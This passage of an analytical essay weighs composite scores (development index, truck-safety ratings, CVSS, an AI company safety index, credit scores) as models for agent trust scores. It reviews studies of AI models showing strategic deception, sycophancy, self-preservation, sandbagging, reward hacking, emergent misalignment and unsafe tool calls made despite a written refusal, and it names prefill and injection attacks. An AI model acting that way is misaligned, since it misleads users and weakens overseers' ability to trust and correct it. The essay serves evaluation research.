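His objection is easy to check. The index counts life expectancy (L) from a minimum of 20 years. It uses the logarithm of income per head (Y), from a minimum that is now $100. Under a geometric mean, one more year of life expectancy therefore raises the total as much as an increase in income of about

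Y × ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

Under the new formula, a year of life is worth $58 in a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, and about $5,180 in a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80. An arithmetic mean with the same minimums and the index's current maximums would give $102 and $5,090. The new formula nearly halves the value of a year of life in the poor country and hardly changes it in the rich one.

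The designers wanted to stop countries from offsetting bad results with good ones, and the new formula did reduce this. But it also gives small gains in income a large effect on the poor country's score, because that country's income is so close to the minimum. Likewise, someone building a trust score for agents who switches to a geometric mean to protect injection resistance also increases the reward for small improvements on every other low dimension, including ones that matter much less, such as resource efficiency.

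Ravallion wanted the index's trade-offs stated openly. An issuer of trust scores could publish a short table showing, for a few typical profiles, how many points of output quality make up for one lost point of injection resistance. Readers could then disagree with the rates, which they can't do if they see only the weights.

### Truck and bus companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees US truck and bus companies, stopped combining its safety scores into a total. Its old system, SafeStat, scored companies from 0 to 100 in four areas (accidents, drivers, vehicles and safety management), with 100 the worst. It added up only the scores of 75 or more, counting accidents double and drivers one and a half times, and a company needed at least two such scores to get a total. A company with a very bad accident score and no other score of 75 or more therefore had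 no total, and went into a separate category with a lower priority.

FMCSA replaced SafeStat with the Safety Measurement System in 2010, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* lists its seven categories: unsafe driving, crashes, working hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness. In each category, a company gets a percentile that compares it with similar companies, where higher is worse. There is no overall score. If a company exceeds the threshold in even one category, it gets an "alert" (the term used in Safety+Health's *FMCSA makes CSA Safety Measurement System improvements*), and FMCSA puts it on the list for intervention.

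On a scale where higher percentiles are worse, a freight company might be at the 95th percentile for driver fitness, which includes licences and medical certificates, and at the 20th in every other category. Its average would be 31, which looks good, but the current system would issue an alert because of its driver fitness score.

Separate categories also let FMCSA set separate thresholds. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the driver fitness threshold changes from 80 to 90 for general freight and from 65 to 75 for passenger carriers. Under the new thresholds, a bus company at 78 would still get an alert, but a freight company at 78 would not. The thresholds account for both the category and the stakes, since a bus crash can kill many passengers. With a single total, FMCSA could have lowered the weight of driver fitness, but the new weight would have applied to both buses and freight.

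Separate thresholds produce more alerts than a single one. Suppose every company had a percentile in all seven categories, the categories were unrelated, and every threshold was 80. Then 79 per cent of companies would have at least one alert. The true share is lower, since bad results tend to occur together and many small companies have too few inspections to get a percentile. But anyone who gives an agent separate thresholds on many dimensions should expect the same effect and set each one higher than they would a single threshold.

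Dropping the total also didn't end the arguments about weights, because each category is itself a composite. FMCSA gives every violation a severity from 1 to 10. FCCR's *FMCSA Proposes New Safety Monitoring Criteria for Higher Risk Fleets* quotes a notice in which the agency acknowledges criticism of this scale as "overly subjective". Insurance Journal gives the example of a seat-belt violation, which has a severity of 7 though it may be a weaker sign of crash risk than speeding.

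In 2017, a panel of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine completed an independent review ordered by Congress. It found the system broadly sound but too dependent on expert judgement. The panel recommended item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses pupils' answers to estimate both their ability and how informative each question is. In the panel's version, violations took the place of answers, and a company's safety culture took the place of ability. This would have replaced the experts' weights with weights estimated from data, but also brought back something like a single score.

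FMCSA rejected the model in 2023 and proposed simpler changes, which FMCSA (2024) confirmed in a November 2024 notice. The changes reduce the severity scale to two values, separate faults a driver should have noticed from other vehicle maintenance violations, and move drug and alcohol violations into unsafe driving. Sixteen years after dropping the total, the agency is still deciding which kinds of conduct to group together. FMCSA set no starting date when it announced the changes, and its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised in May, still uses the old framework.

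### Software vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies use the number to decide which flaws to fix first, and some rules use it as a pass-or-fail test. In 2007 the payment card industry began requiring merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw rated 4.0 or higher.

In version 3 of CVSS, an assessor describes a flaw by choosing a value for each of eight properties. For example, the effect on confidentiality can be none, low or high. A formula turns these values into numbers (0, 0.22 and 0.56 in this case) and combines them into a base score. There are 2,592 possible descriptions but only 101 possible scores, so very different flaws often get the same score. A flaw that lets a stranger on the internet read every file on a system scores 7.5, and so does one that lets the stranger shut the system down but not read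 anything. A law firm would probably fix the first flaw sooner, and a hospital the second.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published a critique of CVSS in 2018. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, they argued that too many organisations treat the base score as a measure of risk. The score describes how severe a flaw is in general, but risk also depends on whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what the affected system does. Aitel (2019) recommended the critique to other security specialists in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*.

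The critics also objected to the formula, an argument that *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) brought to a wider audience. "Low" and "high" are ranks, so they show which effect is worse but not by how much. The formula assigns them values of 0.22 and 0.56, as if one were two and a half times as bad as the other. Multiplying and adding these values produces a score with a decimal place that the original judgements don't support. Agent scores have the same weakness whenever someone converts "minor" and "serious" violations into points.

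The formula does have evidence in its favour. Mell, Spring and colleagues, in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, agreed that the specification does not justify some of the formula's features, such as raising a number to the fifteenth power in one branch. They then compared its scores with rankings made by the experts who maintain CVSS. The scores differed from the closest expert ranking by 0.13 points on average, and never by more than 0.4. The formula is therefore a fair summary of expert opinion about severity, but the study did not test whether flaws with higher scores cause more harm.

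A good formula also doesn't help if assessors apply it inconsistently. When 59 assessors rated the same flaws a second time, 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings.

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, dropped the formula. Its designers sorted the possible descriptions into 270 sets of similar severity, had experts rank the sets, and derived the scores from that ranking. This answers much of the objection about ranks, because the scores now rest on expert judgments of whole descriptions rather than on multiplying numbers assigned to separate words. The new version also labels each score, so readers can see when it leaves out most of what determines risk. "CVSS-B" scores cover only the flaw itself, while "CVSS-BTE" scores also account for current threats and the user's own systems.

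But the new version does not separate kinds of harm. The flaw that exposes every file and the flaw that shuts the system down now both score 8.7. To tell them apart, a user has to read the string of letters that comes with the score, which lists the assessor's choices. That string is the equivalent of an agent's profile.

### AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain, without a formula for weighing the indicators. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade. These are the grades of five of the companies.

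| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.87) |

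Anthropic has the widest spread of grades among the nine. Its overall grade is C+, but it gets a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which is about controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers called one of its plans in that domain "sensible but entirely inadequate". Readers can't tell from the C+ whether Anthropic publishes the instructions it gives its models, which falls under information sharing, or whether it could keep control of a dangerous model, which falls under existential safety.

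The average also changed little in response to the report's most serious finding. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Since the previous edition, OpenAI's overall grade has fallen from C+ to C, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's have stayed the same, and Meta's has risen from D to D+. Two new indicators may account for part of this pattern, but readers could not tell from the overall grades alone that all four companies had retreated.

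The OECD handbook on composite indicators, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises designers to recalculate an index many times with different weights and aggregation rules, and to report how far each rank moves. The institute publishes no such test, but readers can do a rough one with the letter grades. Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI in every domain, although OpenAI is slightly ahead within the C+ they share for risk assessment. OpenAI equals or beats Google DeepMind in every domain, and Google DeepMind beats Meta in all of them. The order of these four companies therefore hardly depends on the weights.

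Further down the ranking, the weights do affect the order. Alibaba Cloud scores higher than Meta on current harms and would overtake it overall if that domain's weight rose from 17 to about 39 per cent and the other domains shared the rest equally. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87, though its letter grades are the same or worse in every domain. Its lead comes entirely from decimals that the letter grades don't show.

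Changing the aggregation rule would do more damage than changing the weights. Six of the nine companies have an F in existential safety, which is worth 0, so all six would score 0 overall under either a geometric mean of the letter grades or a rule that takes the lowest grade. Meta, which has published a safety framework, would tie with the French company Mistral, which has not published one and failed five of the six domains. The arithmetic mean at least preserves that difference. If the aim is to encourage weak companies to improve, the other two rules are poor choices, because most of those companies would score 0 however much they improved in other domains.

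Missing information affects this index too, because the institute relies mainly on what companies disclose. It admits that it is hard to tell poor safety practice from poor transparency, so a low grade may mean only that a company discloses little.

### Attention and auditing

People who publish indices know most of these objections and publish anyway. The Future of Life Institute argues that commercial competition may reward profit over safety, and that visible, comparable grades press companies to do better. Grades do attract attention, whereas few journalists would write about 37 separate indicators for nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July edition, and the institute lists The New York Times, the Financial Times and Nature among the outlets that featured the previous one.

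It is harder to tell whether attention changes the companies' conduct. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey, which suggests that they care about the result. But xAI, which had answered before, did not this time, and the leading companies weakened their promises while the index was grading them. The grades helped get the report noticed, but the broken promises may have been the bigger news, since Axios put them in its headline and the grades further down.

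The other defence is that outsiders can check an index, though the four differ a great deal in how much can be checked. Anyone can recalculate a hospital's stars from the code and data that CMS publishes, or a CVSS score from its string of letters. The AI Safety Index's evidence and domain grades are public, but each reviewer's grades are confidential, so outsiders can check only how the domain grades are combined into the overall grade. In FMCSA's system, a company can contest one category without contesting the other six.

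Agent trust scores could be equally open. Microsoft's toolkit comes close for anyone who has the logs, because it is open-source. But under the AGTP-TRUST draft, an issuer can withhold both its formula and the dimension scores. A company that receives such a score may have less information than a patient looking up a hospital, although its software may act on the number within milliseconds without anyone reading it.

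## Whether an AI system's behaviours rise and fall together

Averaging does little harm if agents that behave well in one way also behave well in others. For example, honest agents might also stay within scope and resist injected instructions, while dishonest agents fail at all three. Anyone who knew an agent's overall score could then infer most of its profile, and agents like the one in the earlier example, with 90 on three dimensions and 30 on the fourth, would be very rare. If the dimensions vary separately, such agents will be common, and a gate that checks only the overall score will let them through.

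Several studies published in 2026 tested whether behaviours rise and fall together in the language models that agents run on. All found some common tendency, but their estimates of its strength differ widely.

### Correlation, components and effective dimensions

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. If models that score above average on honesty also tend to score above average on privacy, the two scores have a positive correlation. At 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is only a quarter when the correlation is 0.5.

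With 37 behaviours there are 666 pairs to correlate, and principal component analysis summarises the correlations. The first component is the weighted sum of all the scores that varies most from model to model, and each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. If the first component accounts for much of the variation and nearly all the behaviours rise with it, researchers speak of a general factor, a single underlying quantity behind many separate measurements. The best-known example is general intelligence, which psychologists proposed because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

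Effective dimensionality turns the components into a count. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variation that the components account for, then

effective dimensions = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Eight behaviours that moved in perfect step would have one effective dimension. Eight unrelated behaviours would have eight.

### Evidence for a general factor

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. The scenarios put the model under pressure to behave badly. In one, a user with depression wants to give up a stable job for day trading, against a therapist's advice, and begs the model to say the plan will work out. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

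The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3 per cent of the correlations were positive. The first component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation and the second for 7.8 per cent. By the formula above, the 37 behaviours have between two and three effective dimensions. These results strongly support the use of single trust scores.

This factor partly reflects skill. Among the 19 models that also had a score on an index of general capability, the factor correlated with that score at 0.72, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variation. A trust score that follows this factor will therefore partly rank agents by ability rather than integrity. An agent's owner might not mind, since a more capable model may recognise a trap that a weaker one misses. Weak models can also look safe for the wrong reason, like those AgentAudit classed as "safe by incompetence".

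The factor also accounts for some behaviours much better than others. The table shows how closely eight of them follow it.

| Behaviour | Correlation with the first component | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.885 | 78% |
| Using tools safely | 0.578 | 33% |
| Resisting prefill attacks | 0.493 | 24% |
| Accepting valid corrections | 0.468 | 22% |
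| Following the right instructions when they conflict | 0.428 | 18% |
| Not underperforming on purpose in tests | 0.232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

Operators who give an agent tools care a great deal about the behaviours in the middle rows. An agent that reads email has to know whose instructions to follow, yet a model's position on the general factor narrows the likely range of its score on conflicting instructions by only about a tenth. Some of the low correlations may arise because nearly every model scored close to the maximum on accepting corrections and on not underperforming, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. This doesn't explain the result for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, because those scores ranged from 1.80 to 4.76.

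Robustness, which covers prefill attacks and conflicting instructions, was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first overall with 4.66 but scored 3.36 on prefill attacks. Anthropic's three models averaged about 4.5 overall and OpenAI's four about 4.1, but on robustness OpenAI led by 4.43 to 3.92. Someone choosing a model to handle untrusted text would therefore have reason to rank OpenAI's models above Anthropic's.

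### Which way the self-preservation score runs

Self-preservation is the only behaviour that correlates negatively with the general factor. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models high on the factor show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring guide implies the opposite. In the guide's example, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and a model that clearly supports keeping the switch gets a 5. A high score therefore means little self-preservation, and a negative correlation means that the generally better-behaved models did slightly worse. Petrova and Burden's interpretation would be right if they had reversed the scores before the analysis, but they don't mention doing so.

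The correlation is too small to support either reading. With 24 models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction, and the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and another behaviour was −0.26. The result does suggest that an operator can learn almost nothing from an overall score about how a model responds to being shut down.

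### How much of the factor comes from the judge

A single judge can create correlations that aren't in the models. If Claude Opus 4.5 likes a model's general style, it may give that model slightly higher marks on everything, as teachers sometimes do with neat handwriting. Petrova and Burden found that their judge's scores agreed well with people's, with a correlation of 0.84. But when the judge and human raters listed the specific faults in a conversation, their lists barely overlapped (0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). This would make sense if the judge's marks partly reflected an overall impression, though unclear definitions of the faults could also explain it.

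*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompts and scoring methods from five popular safety benchmarks. Changing the scoring method altered the results more than changing the prompts did. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate, where the right answer depends on context. Two benchmarks may therefore rank models differently on privacy, which complicates any test of whether privacy and honesty rise and fall together.

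### The same misalignment rate with different misconduct

The most direct test of what a single number leaves out uses models that researchers deliberately made worse. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and usually measure it with one number, which is how often a judge considers the model's answers to eight standard questions misaligned.

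Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared that number with a profile. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and measured eight behaviours in each: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

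shift = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time.

The single rate measured the overall damage well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of the eight shifts, but it left 40.5 per cent of the variation in the profiles unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. In 63 per cent of those cases, the largest difference was in deception. For example, models fine-tuned on bad mathematics had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but an average deception shift of 0.31.

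Averaging the eight shifts would not have solved this. Gemma-4-31B, one of the eight models, had an average shift of only 0.079, the second lowest. Its deception shift was 0.425, and none of its other shifts was above 0.066. (The formula makes this look more dramatic than it is. The model was already deceptive on 70 per cent of the test items, and fine-tuning added about 12 percentage points.)

Deception is also one of the behaviours that the two judge models scored least reliably. Their agreement with a human's labels was only 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the differences in deception may be scoring errors. Scoring errors can't explain all of the differences, because models given the same kind of fine-tuning with good answers instead of bad ones became less deceptive on average.

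EMERGE also has a result that seems to support using a single number. The eight behaviours varied along only 1.63 effective dimensions. When Domingues and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels, which destroys any real connection between behaviours, the figure rose to 7.38. The first component accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation, and all eight behaviours rose with it.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average profile before calculating the 1.63, so that figure shows how the eight models differ when they receive the same bad training. It leaves out the differences between kinds of bad training, which damage different behaviours. The 40.5 per cent comes from comparing all 104 models, apparently with those differences left in. The standard rate is also a rough measure because it comes from only eight questions,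 but a 56-question version still left 35.8 per cent unexplained.

A misalignment rate shows roughly how far a model has gone wrong, but it gives much less information about which behaviours are affected. Height is a similar measure. Tall people tend to have longer arms and larger feet, so height is a good guide to overall size, but it isn't precise enough to determine someone's shoe size.

The profiles differed most among models with low or moderate misalignment rates and were much more alike among the worst ones. This is awkward for a gate, which turns away the worst agents and admits those with good totals, because the total is a poorer guide to the profile for the agents it admits.

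### Models from one company, and a larger sample

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker common factor. They gathered the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations of deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy, harmful compliance and other conduct. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107.

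To test whether the average correlation of 0.107 could be due to chance, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times and recalculated the average. In 95 per cent of the shuffles it fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the real figure is very unlikely to be chance. It is still small, because two evaluations with that correlation share about 1 per cent of their variation. The first component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, but even shuffled scores gave between 15.3 and 20.8 per cent, because 13 models can differ in at most 12 independent ways and the first component always accounts for more than an equal share.

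Several differences could explain the gap between 0.107 and the 0.54 that Petrova and Burden found. Their sample ran from Mistral's models to Anthropic's, and a wide range of quality makes correlations larger. Models from one company share much of their training and probably differ less. The OpenAI evaluations also came from many teams with different formats and graders, while Petrova and Burden used one judge and one format. Some of the apparent independence between behaviours may come from the evaluations rather than the models. Two of the evaluations test for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly, and even they did not correlate strongly. Even so, an operator choosing between models from the same company can expect an overall score to predict individual behaviours less well than the 24-model study suggests.

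Petrova and Burden called for larger samples because they had fewer models than behaviours. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models but only eight benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation and fitted poorly, while three factors accounted for 77 per cent and fitted well.

One factor is how strictly a model refuses requests. Stricter models tend to do better on three benchmarks of harmful requests and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless ones, so averaging the four scores would partly cancel out these differences. Another factor, which includes the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, is almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so a model's strictness is a poor guide to whether it repeats popular falsehoods.

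A single number works better when it summarises only one kind of conduct. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed how models respond to different types of harmful request in several languages, and found one dominant factor, more than seven times as large as the next. Models seem to refuse requests about different harms by much the same mechanism. This supports combining many tests of refusal into one score, but not averaging that score with one for truthfulness.

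### What happens when training changes one behaviour

Correlations across finished models can't show why behaviours go together. A developer that spends heavily on safety will probably work on honesty, privacy and manipulation together, and its models will score well on all three even if the behaviours are unrelated inside the model. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training could have produced their factor. If so, the factor measures the developer's effort, and the pattern could break if a developer works on one behaviour and neglects the rest.

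Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power. In one copy's training, they replaced 5 per cent of the data with conversations about health and rewarded good conduct in them, such as admitting uncertainty. That copy did better than the other on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

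This is the best evidence that the common factor is more than a by-product of developers' habits, because the extra training covered only one area of conduct and others improved too. However, one of the 19 evaluations got significantly worse. In a larger experiment by the same team, with training in twelve areas, 44 of 53 evaluations improved and three got significantly worse.

Bad conduct spreads less reliably. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two of the 12 became more broadly misaligned with both seeds. Seven training runs produced broad misalignment and 13 made the model less truthful, but only five did both. The paper's percentages imply about 25 runs, and if so, three or four would be expected to do both by chance. Testing only for misalignment would have missed eight runs that made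 the model less truthful.

Behaviours therefore share some causes, at least in the models these teams trained. How much they share depends on the model, its training and which behaviours an evaluator compares.

### Honesty tests in schools

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought they wouldn't be caught. A child might mark his own test with the answer key in front of him, report his own results in an athletic contest, or handle coins he could easily pocket. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported that a child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another, and that the average correlation between different tests was only about 0.23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was less a general trait than a set of habits tied to particular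 situations.

In an influential 1979 reply, Seymour Epstein argued that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as one question is a poor measure of a pupil's arithmetic. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the average for one set of days predicted the average for another far better than one day's behaviour predicted the next day's.

A standard formula shows how far this goes. If k tests have an average correlation of r with each other, their total correlates with the total of k similar tests at

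k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine tests and r = 0.23, the result is 0.73, so a child's total over nine honesty tests is a fairly good guide to the total over nine others. The correlation between the total and one new test of the same kind is lower:

r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the schoolchildren this gives 0.41. The table applies both formulas to the AI studies as well.

| Study | Average correlation | Tests in the total | Total with a similar total | Total with one new test |
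|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartshorne and May | 0.23 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 0.107 | 33 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Petrova and Burden | 0.54 | 37 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The OpenAI data offer a check on the last column. Jagadeesh and colleagues left out each evaluation in turn and predicted it from the first component of the others. The average correlation was 0.288, almost exactly what the formula gives.

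Epstein's argument supports a single score for some purposes. A company that wants the model with the best overall conduct across thousands of varied tasks can learn a lot from a total, even if the separate behaviours are only weakly related. The total may also be a sensible starting estimate for an agent with no record. Gating is harder because a gate decides about one action at a time, so the last column is the relevant one. Adding more tests helps only up to a point, because the total's correlation with one new test can't exceed the square root of r, which is 0.33 for the OpenAI evaluations.

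### From differences between models to the conduct of one agent

All the correlations between AI behaviours in this section come from comparing models with each other. An operator usually wants to know whether an agent that has behaved well in one respect will behave well in another, which these correlations don't establish. Suppose one model passes 95 per cent of honesty tests and 95 per cent of privacy tests, and another passes 60 per cent of each. Honesty and privacy are perfectly correlated across the two models, but within either model, lying on one occasion may still be unrelated to breaching privacy on another.

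The difference matters most to a company that runs all its agents on the same model. Those agents share the model's position on the general factor, so the factor can't explain why one behaves worse than another. Those differences come from the agents' instructions, tools, permissions and the material they read. None of the studies of general factors varied these things, so the company can't cite the studies as evidence that its agents differ along a single scale.

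One agent's conduct also varies from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model makes consistently, and variance is the error that changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even within a single coding task, runs with more actions than usual were less consistent with each other than shorter runs, although both groups scored about equally well. A long record of quick file reads may therefore make an agent look steadier than it would be in a forty-step payment process. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance, but an agent can't make the same payment ten times and average the results.

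A model's conduct in text is a poor guide to its conduct in tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in their written answer while making the forbidden tool call, such as a query for patient records. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open models on plainly harmful requests and found that 33.6 per cent of their harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat.

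Part of the reason seems to be that, in four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Strengthening that signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so something else about having tools must contribute. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small trial in which teaching models to refuse in text also reduced harmful tool calls in three models without affecting harmless ones. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, made fewer harmful calls after the training, but its harmless calls also fell, to 80.7 per cent.

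These comparisons are between what an agent says and what it does, not between its uses of different tools. An agent's record with files may predict its conduct with payments better than its chat record does, because handling files and handling payments both involve choosing tool calls. But a trust score that mixes chat evaluations with logged actions combines evidence that can conflict within a single turn.

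Correlations also reveal little about rare, severe failures. Petrova and Burden had about 24 scenarios for each behaviour. A model that made a disastrous mistake once in 500 such situations would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through all 24 without an error, and would then look the same as a model that never made it. In EMERGE, help with weapons of mass destruction shifted least of all the behaviours and followed the average shift least closely. Keeping the full profile wouldn't help detect rare failures, because with too few tests the score for the individual behaviour would miss them too.

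## Credit scores: one number built to predict one outcome

Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft models its agent scoring on the consumer credit score, which US lenders have relied on for decades and which also turns many kinds of conduct into one number. But a credit score predicts one specific event, and a lender can wait and see whether it happens.

### From a credit file to a score

Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep files on most American consumers. Lenders report each account's limit, balance and payment record, and the bureaus add bankruptcies and debts that have gone to collection agencies. FICO, the company whose scores most large US lenders use, uses this file to calculate a number, generally between 300 and 850, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. FICO (2026) publishes the approximate share of the score that each group of facts accounts for.

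| Factor group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Late payments, bankruptcies, how recent and how serious they are |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and how much of the available credit they use up |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the oldest and newest accounts |
| Credit mix | 10% | Credit cards, car loans, mortgages |
| New credit | 10% | Recent applications and newly opened accounts |

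The score ignores income, savings and everything else outside the file.

These percentages look like the weights in Microsoft's toolkit, but FICO gets its formula from data. *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that FICO's analysts take two snapshots of each person's file, 24 months apart. The earlier snapshot supplies the facts that go into the score, and the later one shows whether the person turned out to be a good or a bad payer. A common definition of a bad payer is someone with a debt 90 or more days past due. FICO (2021) tests its Score 10 on how well it predicts debts that late. VantageScore, a company the three bureaus own, has a rival score that ranks people by how likely they are to have such a debt (VantageScore, 2022).

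The analysts then look for the formula that best separates good payers from bad ones. Hoadley (2000), in *A Quadratic Programming Solution to the FICO Credit Scoring Problem*, describes the company's classic task as maximising "divergence". The usual formula for this is

divergence = (average score of good payers − average score of bad payers)² ÷ average variance of the two groups

Suppose good payers average 720 and bad payers 620, with a standard deviation of 80 points in each group. The divergence is 100² ÷ 80², or about 1.56. If a heavier penalty for late payments widened the gap to 110 points without changing the spread, the divergence would rise to about 1.89, giving the analysts a reason to keep the change. FICO says the importance of any factor depends on the rest of the person's file, so the published percentages are a rough summary of the formula rather than fixed weights.

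In a credit score, letting a strength compensate for a weakness has a clear meaning. Suppose two people both score 680. One has an old late payment and low balances, and the other has always paid on time but has credit cards near their limits. Their equal scores imply that they are about equally likely to stop paying, and a lender with thousands of customers of each type can test this by counting defaults. An agent score that lets output quality offset poor injection resistance can't be tested this way unless its builders name an event that both dimensions are supposed to predict.

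### Different scores for different loans

Lenders use different scores for different loans, even though the scores all predict the same kind of event. A base FICO score predicts whether someone will fail to pay a debt of any kind. According to myFICO's *FICO® Scores Versions*, the company also sells Auto Scores and Bankcard Scores, which it tunes to car loans and credit cards and which run from 250 to 900. Most car lenders use an Auto Score. Mortgage lenders typically use older versions of the base score, one from each bureau, and take the middle one. If two people apply together, lenders typically take the lower of their two middle scores, so a husband's 780 does not make up for his wife's 640.

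A car loan and a credit card are much more alike than reading a file and sending money, because both are debts and the borrower fails on both by not paying. If lenders still find separate scores for each worth buying, separate scores would probably help even more with agents. But the specialised credit scores share a foundation with the base score, and many lenders use the base score alone. A general agent score could be a similar starting point that someone then adjusts for each action class.

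Besides the score, lenders ask about income, and for a mortgage or car loan they consider the value of the property or car, which they can sell if the borrower stops paying. Lenders also set their own cut-offs. In FICO's example, one lender offers its lowest interest rates only to people with scores above 730, and another only to people above 760.

### Which scores US mortgage lenders may use

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, strongly influence which scores mortgage lenders use. For decades they accepted only one model, Classic FICO. Since 9 September 2026, any lender they have approved may use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0, according to *Credit Scores* (2026), a page from their regulator, FHFA. The lender can choose the model loan by loan but must use the same one for everyone on a loan.

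Lenders took up the new option quickly. VantageScore's model rose from 5 per cent of newly securitised mortgages (those bundled so that investors can buy a share of the repayments) in September to more than 20 per cent in October, according to the company's own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). A newer FICO model, 10T, should follow. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) gives the November timetable, which targets a pilot in December 2027 and general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO would retire. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both VantageScore's model and 10T from January 2027.

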